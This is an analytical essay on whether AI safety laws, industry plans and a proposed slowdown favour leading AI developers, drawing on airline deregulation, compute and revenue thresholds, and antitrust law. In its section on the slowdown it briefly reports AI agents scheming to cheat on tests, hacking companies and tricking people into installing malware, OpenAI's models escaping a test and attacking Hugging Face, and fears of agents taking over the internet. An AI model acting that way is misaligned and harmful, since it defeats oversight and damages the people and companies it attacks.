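Erickson extends Stigler's point about the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), claiming that in 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier, meaning a large airline that flew the main routes between cities. This claim is essentially correct. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, write that the board effectively ruled out any completely new national airline after 1938. Ascik counted 79 applications for trunk certificates between 1950 and the start of 1978, and the board had granted none of them.

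People could still start airlines. According to Ascik, 86 new ones had joined the industry since 1938. After the Second World War the board licensed "local service" carriers to fly to smaller cities, but it mostly kept them off the trunk airlines' routes. The local carriers still had less than 10 per cent of domestic traffic in 1978. By then, mergers had reduced the original 16 trunk airlines to 11, even though passenger traffic had grown by at least 14 per cent a year on average.

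Restricting entry left passengers with little choice. On 23 of the 100 busiest routes in 1958, a single airline carried at least 90 per cent of the traffic, and on another 57, two airlines together carried that share. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas, beyond the board's control, charged much lower fares than airlines on similar interstate routes.

Congress began to phase out the board's control of routes and fares in 1978. *Policies for the Deregulated Airline Industry* (Kaplan and Dayton, 1988), a Congressional Budget Office study, found that new low-cost airlines entered the market and fares fell. But the largest airlines eventually carried a bigger share of national traffic than they had under regulation. They had built networks around hub airports, rewarded frequent flyers and used their own booking systems to influence travel agents. Competition on a typical route still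 increased, because the large airlines flew more of each other's routes. Repealing a restriction on AI companies could likewise bring in newcomers and lower prices without removing the advantages Google gets from Android and Search.

### Safety rules that allowed entry

The board's refusals and the 1978 reform had little to do with safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had taken over safety regulation in 1958, and the reform left the FAA's rules in place. After 1978, new airlines still had to satisfy the FAA but no longer had to show that the public needed them.

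Heritage Foundation's *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety* reports that the number of airlines offering scheduled passenger service rose from 41 in 1978 to 175 after deregulation, despite many mergers. The newcomers to interstate routes included Southwest, which had flown only within Texas, former charter airlines such as World, and new companies such as People Express, according to a presentation by the economist Oster (2012). Safety certification surely cost them money, but it did not keep them out of the market as the Civil Aeronautics Board had.

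The evidence is mixed on whether the newcomers were as safe. The Cato Institute, which favoured deregulation, cites Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler's study of 1982 to 1985. The study found that new airlines had a higher accident rate on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they seemed to spend at least as large a share of their resources on maintenance as the big airlines. A comparison of passengers' risk of death between 1979 and 1986 was much less favourable to new jet airlines, though fatal crashes are so rare that a few can change the result. Even so, the death rate on American jet airlines as a whole kept falling after 1978.

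Safety rules may even have helped the new airlines. Passengers can't inspect an engine, so they might have avoided an unfamiliar airline if they hadn't known the government checked it. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a costly measure can leave consumers better off despite a higher price if it makes them sufficiently more willing to buy. An independent safety test could similarly help an unknown AI developer sell to hospitals, provided the hospitals trust the test.

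### Which comparisons carry over to AI?

The CAB controlled which airlines could enter the market. An applicant had to prove that its service was required by "public convenience and necessity", and a trunk airline that wanted to fly a competitor's route had to show that it would not harm the competitor. The CAB could therefore reject an airline, however safe, because it thought there were already enough. The FAA, which regulated safety, approved any airline that met its standards, regardless of how many competitors it had.

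An AI law that requires developers to pass a published test is more like the FAA's rules than the board's, so the board's record is little help in predicting the law's effects. The board is a better comparison when officials can refuse permission for reasons unrelated to danger or don't publish their criteria, as with the White House's August framework. A safety rule can also limit entry in practice if only the current leaders can pass the test or newcomers can't get an appointment to take it.

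The success of new airlines is more encouraging for companies that build apps than for companies that train models. People Express could buy an aeroplane that the FAA had already certified, much as a tutoring company could build its app on a model that had already passed a safety test. A new developer of frontier models is more like a new manufacturer of airliners, and very few companies have entered that business. The FAA could also learn from decades of accident investigations, while AI regulators have much less experience of which tests predict real harm.

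The GDPR comparison is strongest for businesses that worry about being held responsible for their AI supplier's mistakes. It is weaker for consumers, who rarely face legal risk when they choose a chatbot. The cases also differ because a website with 14 suppliers can drop two and still use plenty of small ones, while a company that uses a single AI model can't use a small supplier if it chooses a large one.

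## Do current and proposed AI safety laws favour the largest developers?

Four laws now set safety duties for developers of advanced general-purpose models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the European Union's AI Act. The state laws put nearly all their burden on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they do little to protect those companies from smaller rivals. The EU's law has no revenue test, and the most detailed bill in Congress would cover some companies that the state laws barely regulate.

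It also matters whether a law only requires disclosure or gives officials power over release. A disclosure law requires a developer to publish or report certain information but lets it release its model when it likes. Only a power over release, which lets officials stop a model from reaching customers or withdraw it later, is controlled access in the strong sense.

### What the enacted laws require

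All four laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. They measure it in arithmetic operations, and the American laws set it at 10²⁶. The table shows each law's heaviest duties. New York's start date comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* and its compute threshold from the insurance-training company IRMI. Illinois's figures come from McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* and the Daily Herald.

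| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
| Annual revenue threshold | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report incidents | Similar to California's | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, keep the model secure |
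| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027, audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

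A company that passes California's compute threshold but earns less than $500 million has much lighter duties. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it must publish a report with each new frontier model listing the release date, supported languages, intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the company. Illinois asks for similar information and accepts an ordinary system card, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. Writing these few pages costs little compared with training a frontier model.

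According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the first version of the act covered any company that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It would have applied to a start-up with rich investors and almost no customers. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed to replace that test with the $500 million revenue requirement, which exempts such a company until its revenue reaches that threshold.

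Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier draft of California's law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. An Illinois auditor must have shown competence in frontier model safety and cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Few firms will meet both conditions at first, so a company that has just passed $500 million may have to compete with OpenAI and Google for those firms' time.

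The EU AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose models. All providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those that release open-weight models under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk also have the duties in the table and cannot use the open-weight exemption.

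The EU's maximum fine can also weigh more heavily on smaller companies. The maximum is the higher of €15 million and three per cent of turnover, so the €15 million figure applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 million could in theory owe 30 per cent of it. The Commission must set fines in proportion to the offence and is unlikely to go that far, but a cautious investor might still consider the possibility.

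### Do these laws control release?

The state laws are almost entirely about disclosure. A developer must describe how it assesses catastrophic risks and then follow that process, but it does not need government approval before releasing a model. The first version of New York's law also prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators dropped that rule when they brought the law closer to California's.

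CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, also found that the most demanding state bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice" became law. Rules based on the leading laboratories' own methods can burden newcomers, but California's revenue threshold greatly reduces this problem. California's law also lets each large developer write its own safety framework, so a company with an unusual design does not have to copy a competitor's methods. It must still explain how it takes account of industry best practice.

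The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But a company can meet every disclosure requirement and still release a dangerous model.

If the European Commission finds a serious risk, it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But providers don't need permission before releasing a model, so the law imposes no waiting period.

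Open-weight release remains legal under all four laws. California's security duty applies to unreleased parameters, and none of the state laws requires a developer to control copies after publication. EU law is stricter on the largest open-weight models, whose providers must keep reducing risks they can no longer fully control.

### From licences to Anthropic's testing plan

Earlier proposals would have given governments more control. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) called for safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and ways to make developers comply. To secure compliance, it discussed giving a regulator enforcement powers, or requiring a licence to deploy or even develop a frontier model. Critics of controlled access fear licensing most, because nobody can enter the market without official approval.

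The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published in June, would let a government agency block models without requiring a licence for each one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called the plan a legislative proposal and compared it with the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. The framework consists of recommended provisions and options, so legislators would still have to write the bill.

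The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to publish a risk report every six months and test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Within six months of the law's passage, they would also have to start giving an independent evaluator access to their unredacted reports and most capable models. The evaluator would publish its own review.

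An agency could step in if a developer had not done the required work, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either of them found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could fine the developer, forbid it to deploy further covered models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. A developer that had met the requirements could release a model without waiting for the agency's approval. This makes the plan less of a barrier to entry than a licence, and less like aircraft certification than Amodei's comparison suggests.

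Anthropic lists several safeguards against misuse of this power. The agency might have to ask a court for every remedy. It might also be limited to acting on the listed violations rather than its own assessment of a model's risk. A third safeguard would hold all models of equivalent ability to the same standards and let developers challenge decisions quickly in court. No developer could gain or lose "on grounds unrelated to the model's evaluation record" or its dangerous capabilities. Anthropic could have cited such a rule in June, when the government withdrew Fable 5 but left models with similar abilities on sale.

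But the framework invites legislators to "mix and match" remedies and protections, so a legislature could adopt the blocking power without the equal-treatment rule. Amodei's essay, by contrast, says that the power must come with protection against political favouritism.

Two other parts of the plan could help large developers. Anthropic admits that the independent evaluation industry is not yet mature, and a developer could face penalties because it could not find a qualified evaluator in time. The plan suggests random assignment of evaluators in high-stakes cases and public funding for new ones, which would help if the money arrived before the deadline. It would also create channels for covered developers to tell each other about known distillation attacks. Shared reports could stop a thief from moving from one provider to the next, but they could also lead every major provider to refuse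 the same start-up because of one provider's report, which the framework gives the start-up no way to see or contest.

OpenAI published its plan eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan gave much more detail on preemption, the replacement of state laws by federal law, than on its thresholds, measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. Without thresholds, nobody can tell which of OpenAI's competitors the plan would cover.

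### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July with support from both parties. Its three tiers cover only developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
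| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a safety framework, yearly audit, registration and fees |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months |

One of the sponsors, Scott Franklin, said that the bill focused "only on the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That description fits the top tier better than the middle one. The spending test of $50 million over three years works out to less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the states' threshold. It exempts ordinary start-ups but covers a well-funded one trying to catch up with the leaders.

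The bill handles the shortage of evaluators better than Anthropic's plan. Very large developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one with the capacity to take on a client, and Congress's auditors would report every year on barriers to entering the verification business.

Its emergency powers are a form of controlled access. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", including for "particular persons or categories of persons", so an order could leave a model available only to approved companies. This power applies to all three tiers, and breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

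The bill would add protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The secretary would have to set out the preliminary basis for an order, state what would end it, show the developer the evidence at a hearing and notify Congress within three days. The government would have to follow this procedure whenever it limited a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But a provisional order could last up to 45 days, and courts could hear only constitutional claims until a final order replaced it. The government could therefore have withdrawn Fable 5 for the same 19 days under this bill and restored it before courts could hear other claims. The secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones. The bill also has no equivalent of Anthropic's equal-treatment rule, though a court could set aside a final order as arbitrary.

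The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that limited this to three years, but the July bill sets no end date. A single set of rules would save every developer money, which would matter most to smaller ones. But for some challengers, it would replace several light state duties with a heavier federal one.

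The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Kelley (2026) reported in August that a Democratic member wanted a committee to take it up in September (*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). No AI bill that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Any new law would then have to survive a veto from a president whose administration prefers light regulation (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*).

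### What would compliance cost?

The best-known estimates cover a different part of the EU AI Act, its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. The higher set-up figure would be about 8 per cent of a firm's €4 million annual budget. A firm that already had such a system would pay much less.

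The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used figures from the same study to estimate that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The study's researchers objected that the Center had applied the full cost to companies that already did much of the required work. Both sides estimated the effects of a draft of the law, and neither examined frontier developers.

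Those figures are still a useful warning about where the costs fall. A safety framework for a frontier model might take a team of specialists months to write, but its developer will have spent $100 million or more on training. A small company selling hiring software could face a smaller compliance bill that takes up a much larger share of its budget.

### Three developers under the same rules

The following invented companies show how the thresholds work.

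- The leader earns $30 billion a year and spends $20 billion a year on AI development.
- The challenger has earned $90 million in three years and spent $1.8 billion on AI, $900 million of it in the past year. It has just trained a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.
- The adapter has a budget of $4 million. It fine-tunes another company's open-weight model, originally trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, to tutor schoolchildren.

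| Rule | Leader | Challenger | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Full duties | Light duties | Probably none |
| Illinois | Full duties and a yearly audit | Light duties | Probably none |
| EU AI Act, model rules | Full duties | Full duties | None |
| Anthropic's framework | Full duties | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Top tier | Middle tier, with a yearly audit | Probably none |

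The challenger's obligations vary most. It has none under Anthropic's framework, but would be covered if it spent another $101 million a year. The framework therefore burdens this challenger less than the EU's law or the House bill does, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic wrote it mainly to burden start-ups.

The middle tier of the House bill would probably not drive the challenger out of the market. If an audit and compliance team cost $2 million a year, as in the earlier invented example, that would be 0.2 per cent of the challenger's annual spending and 0.01 per cent of the leader's. The penalties could matter more, because publishing a report two weeks late could cost either company up to $14 million, or 1.6 per cent of the challenger's annual spending and 0.07 per cent of the leader's.

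The table marks the adapter "probably" because the American definitions are slightly unclear. Under them, a model's training total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. The adapter's finished model therefore exceeds 10²⁶ operations, even though the adapter contributed almost none of them. A sensible reading would make only the original company a frontier developer, since it did the training. If a regulator disagreed, the adapter would have to publish a short report and meet the incident deadlines, and under the House bill a single day's violation could cost it a quarter of its budget. Legislators could remove the doubt with one sentence. The European Commission's guidelines already do something similar by treating a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute.

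### Falling costs

Training-compute thresholds that exempt small firms today can cover more of them later as the price of computing falls. Suppose a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips for $2 an hour each and uses 40 per cent of their theoretical capacity. Each chip then performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. If the price of computing fell by 30 per cent a year, the same run would cost about $48 million after three years and $24 million after five.

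More companies would then cross the American compute threshold, but those with modest revenue would have only the light duties. The EU's threshold protects smaller companies less, because any company that does a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes on the full duties, whatever its revenue. Such a run already costs about $14 million on the same assumptions. The Commission could prevent this by changing the threshold in time.

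Better training methods cause the opposite problem, because a model can become dangerous without reaching the threshold. DeepSeek's V3, which the company released in December 2024 and later used as the base for R1, illustrates the gap. A standard estimate of training compute multiplies six by the number of parameters active for each token and the number of tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

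DeepSeek-V3 was a strong model for its time, but its training used only about a thirtieth of the American laws' compute threshold and a third of the EU's. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called the threshold of 10²⁶ operations an acceptable start but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

Regulators who wanted to cover such models would have to lower the compute threshold or test for dangerous abilities directly, and either change could bring in smaller firms. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but never lower them, which rules out the first option. This protects small developers from a gradual expansion of the law, but it also leaves the government without these powers over a cheap but dangerous model. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on abilities may eventually make sense, but does not say whether the revenue and spending tests would remain,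 which matters most to small developers.

### Duties that reach small firms through their suppliers

An exempt firm can still lose its model because of a rule that applies to the model's developer. Under the House bill, an emergency order against a frontier model would by default also cover fine-tuned versions of it and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. If the order targeted an open-weight model that the firm had adapted, it would bind the original developer and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with it. An independent company running its own copy might not be bound, but one that relied on the developer for hosting or updates would probably lose them.

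Developers may also withhold models from a region where they consider the law too uncertain. In 2024 Meta decided not to offer its multimodal Llama models, which could interpret both images and text, to companies based in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The dispute mainly concerned the use of personal data for training, so it is weak evidence of what the AI Act's safety duties cost. But small European firms that wanted to build on the models lost access to them, although they were not involved in the dispute.

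Other duties depend on how a product is used. The adapter has no duties under the EU's rules for models, but if its tutoring app also graded exams or decided which course a child could take, it could fall under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those rules include some concessions for small businesses but no general exemption. The American frontier laws mostly do not cover such uses, and the House bill would let states continue to regulate them and to protect children who use AI.

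## Have leading AI companies shaped safety policy to protect themselves?

The leading AI companies clearly influence safety policy. Officials consult them, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published their own plans for federal legislation. Six technology companies also signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026. It is harder to establish whether they have used this influence to protect themselves, because a company might ask for the same rule whether it fears a catastrophe or its competitors.

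### What would count as evidence

A convincing case would need to show that a company had access to the people writing a rule, that the rule changed in the way the company wanted, that the company gained from the change, and that the public lost. Access is the easiest to document, but it proves little by itself because officials may simply need the companies' expertise. The public's loss is the hardest to document because it requires comparing the rule with a version that never took effect.

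The review period in the June executive order fell from 90 days to 30 after industry objections and reported calls to Trump from technology leaders. The change gave developers more time, but the reports don't establish that the calls caused it. It is unclear whether the public lost anything, because nobody knows what reviewers would have found in the other 60 days.

A shorter review also helps every developer that would have faced it, including a newcomer with its first frontier model, so this change is not evidence that the companies were shutting out rivals.

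Companies are also rarely the only groups advising officials. According to Semafor, frontier laboratories and public advocacy groups were both giving congressional staff feedback on the unpublished text of an AI safety bill that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on. Small developers and the general public had not seen the text, so they could not comment on it.

### An attempt to count cases of capture

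In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how AI companies influence regulation. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, based on earlier research and media reports. They then searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms by hand and found 249 instances. The most common categories were efforts to shape how people think and talk about AI, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

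These numbers come from press coverage, so a different selection of articles could have produced a different total. The study also uses "capture" more loosely than Carpenter and Moss do. A company that ignores copyright law, for example, may be breaking a rule, but it has not turned the rule to its own advantage. The count can document influence, and so a risk of capture, but it can't show whether a particular law would have served the public better without the industry's involvement.

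The study is more helpful on what the companies and their allies argue for. Birhane and colleagues most often found the arguments that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. These are normally arguments for fewer rules. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors would have to argue for more regulation, as Anthropic does.

### The case against Anthropic, and its defence

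Anthropic attracts most of the suspicion because it asks for regulation more openly than its competitors. In June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* later made that accusation. It compared Anthropic to makers of patented medicines designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could reach the market, and said restrictions on open-source AI were the first pillar of Amodei's plan.

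The political communication scholar Dave Karpf made a more careful version of the charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepted that Amodei's fears were genuine but argued that Amodei consistently asks for rules that give Anthropic an advantage, because they would require other companies to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. This fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, since a rule costs least for a company that already complies with it. But a company that believed in testing would also start before the law required it and want others to do the same. Cases where Anthropic supported a rule that was expensive for Anthropic itself would help separate the two motives.

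In August, Amodei argued publicly with David Sacks and the investor Gavin Baker. Sacks said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue American driving licences. In a post on X, Amodei said Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones (Fortune, 2026). As examples, he pointed to the $500 million exemption in California's SB 53 and said Anthropic had objected that the exemption in an earlier California bill, SB 1047, was too low. He also said the company had asked the government to test frontier models more rigorously than weaker ones.

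The SB 1047 example supports his case, because a company trying to burden start-ups would not ask to exempt more of them. But it isn't conclusive, because a company with almost no revenue is not yet much of a threat to Anthropic. Well-funded companies a few months behind are more important rivals, and Anthropic's June framework would exempt some of them too.

Amodei also said that six months earlier most of the industry had been pushing to block all state regulation of AI, with no apparent federal rules to replace it. He is not a neutral source on his competitors, but his account matches the arguments that Birhane and colleagues recorded. If he is right, the more common danger in AI is corrosive capture, in which companies get safety rules weakened.

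### The call for a slowdown

In autumn 2026 the leading companies asked to work together to slow the improvement of their own models, which could affect competition more directly.

On 3 September, five legislators from New York, Illinois and California urged the laboratories to slow down, an idea that did not begin with a company's lobbyists. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, Gounardes, Bores and colleagues (2026) cited reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software.

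Nine days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his alarm at the incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, a group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

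His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

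Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let evaluators confirm it. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He also wrote that a coordinated plan would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that the word "frontier" sounded statesmanlike but protected the leading companies from competition, and noted that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had agreed with Amodei within hours. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported critics' concern that a slowdown could consolidate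 the frontier laboratories' power just as many others were trying to catch up.

The industry was not united, however. Mark Zuckerberg did not want to join an "AI OPEC", according to *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026). Like the oil exporters' cartel, an AI cartel would lose its power if a large producer stayed outside and kept selling. Meta has the money and the chips to take advantage if its competitors slow down. Their agreement would have to include Meta or be temporary, or they would lose part of their lead.

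### Why the companies wanted an antitrust exemption

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that harm competition. Competitors usually get into trouble for fixing prices, but customers also lose if companies agree to improve their products more slowly. In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it.

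In his September essay, Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow waiver for some safety conversations and that it would help if the government mediated. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

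Four consumers sued on 18 September, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want an injunction and triple damages. They rely on executives' public statements and press reports to argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and don't need to, because people can sincerely fear a product and still make an agreement that restricts competition.

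The public statements prove that the companies talked to each other and liked the idea of slowing down, but they are weaker evidence that the companies agreed on any particular limit. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had new models at the top of the rankings, so customers could not easily have noticed if the two companies had agreed to slow down.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Lehane's statement gives sceptics some support, since three competitors had worked together for weeks without an exemption. But the lawsuit came three days after his statement, which suggests that the legal risk is real. A company would want protection from such a suit whether or not it intended to collude.

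### The Banks–Schiff bill

Congress already had a proposal for an exemption, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. A companion House bill had five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors.

The sponsors presented it as a defence against Chinese espionage and distillation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* makes a similar case, arguing that distillation helps Chinese laboratories stay close behind American companies that are not working together to stop it. But the bill also covers weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control over AI, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes these dangers substantially more likely. It has two exemptions:

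- Companies could share information and help each other with these risks.
- They could also agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI.

The second exemption is broad enough to cover much of what Amodei proposed seven weeks later. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in advance, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. Under the bill's definition, no more than an insubstantial part of an agreement could serve any other purpose. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove good faith and exclusive purpose, or if the agreement was reasonably likely to increase the risks overall.

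These are serious limits. Two companies that slowed down partly to save money would have trouble meeting the "exclusive purpose" test, if a court could discover their motives. But the Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret, even from people who requested them under freedom of information law, so a start-up harmed by an agreement might not know it existed.

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation and boycotts. In the bill's text, those prohibitions apply only to the exemption for sharing information, not to agreements that limit the release or use of AI. Price-fixing would still fail the "exclusive purpose" test, but a boycott might pass it.

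If three developers suspected that a start-up was distilling their models for a Chinese company and agreed to stop serving it, they might defend this as limiting the "use" of AI to reduce a security risk. The start-up could sue, and the developers would have to prove their good faith, but a small company that has lost its suppliers may not survive a long lawsuit. Extending the list of prohibited conduct to both exemptions would reduce this danger, although Congress would need to say when companies could jointly cut off a real attacker.

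The bill's supporters resemble Yandle's alliance of Baptists and bootleggers. They include Google, which would benefit from the exemption, and groups that campaign on AI safety, such as Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Some have no obvious commercial stake. Gale Slater of American Compass, a conservative think tank, acknowledged that sharing information between rivals can harm competition but thought the exemption was well crafted to minimise this harm.

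### Would a slowdown protect the leaders?

Both sides of this argument can be right, because the effect depends on who has to slow down. Suppose we measure progress in months at today's pace, and a follower is six months behind the leader. If the leader slows to a fraction s of its old pace and the follower doesn't slow at all, the follower catches up after this many months:

t = 6 / (1 − s)

The follower needs 12 months to catch up if the leader halves its pace, and 60 months if the leader slows by only a tenth. The next table compares several possible agreements, each of which halves the pace of the companies it covers.

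| Who slows down | Follower's gap after a year, in months of progress | Time needed to cover that gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 | 6 months |
| Everyone | 6 | 12 months |
| Only the leader | 0 | None |
| The leader, and anyone within two months of it | 2 | 4 months |
| The leader, but only in its public releases | 0 behind the public model, 6 behind the private one | 6 months for the private one |

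A slowdown that applies to every company should worry critics most. If all of them develop models at half the speed, the gap in ability stays the same, but the follower needs twice as long to cover it, so the leader can sell the better model for longer. The leaders would also save money. Anthropic spends so much on computing partly because it can't let OpenAI or Google get ahead, and if they all slowed down, each could spend less without losing customers to the others. Consumers would then wait longer for better models, even if no small company had to close.

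The result is very different if only the leaders slow down. Amodei said in August that Anthropic preferred this approach, which would limit the pace of the best models without constraining developers that were catching up, including makers of open-weight models. He said this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers". That is hard to reconcile with his statement in September that a slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage. He may have meant that the frontier companies would keep their positions relative to one another. But if challengers catch up, the leaders will lose some of their advantage over everyone else.

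A private agreement binds only the companies that join it, so without a law the followers would remain free to advance. But the leaders sell computing power and model access to competitors, and could hold followers back by limiting those sales. An agreement to limit the "use" of AI might therefore affect companies that never signed it. A law could also bind followers directly, depending on its threshold.

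The fourth row of the table is probably the best option a safety-minded legislator could offer challengers. If a model is dangerous enough to slow down, a rival's equally capable model is too, so letting the rival continue at full speed would defeat the purpose. Followers could come close to the leader but not overtake it. A smaller zone would let them come closer, but evaluators would have less time to notice that a new model had reached the frontier.

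The last row is the least attractive version for both competition and safety. A leader that delayed releases but kept improving its models in private would appear to be losing its lead while keeping it. Any limit would therefore have to cover development, and someone outside the company would have to check it. This is the best argument for Amodei's first step, since evaluators who can see training in progress could tell whether a company had slowed down.

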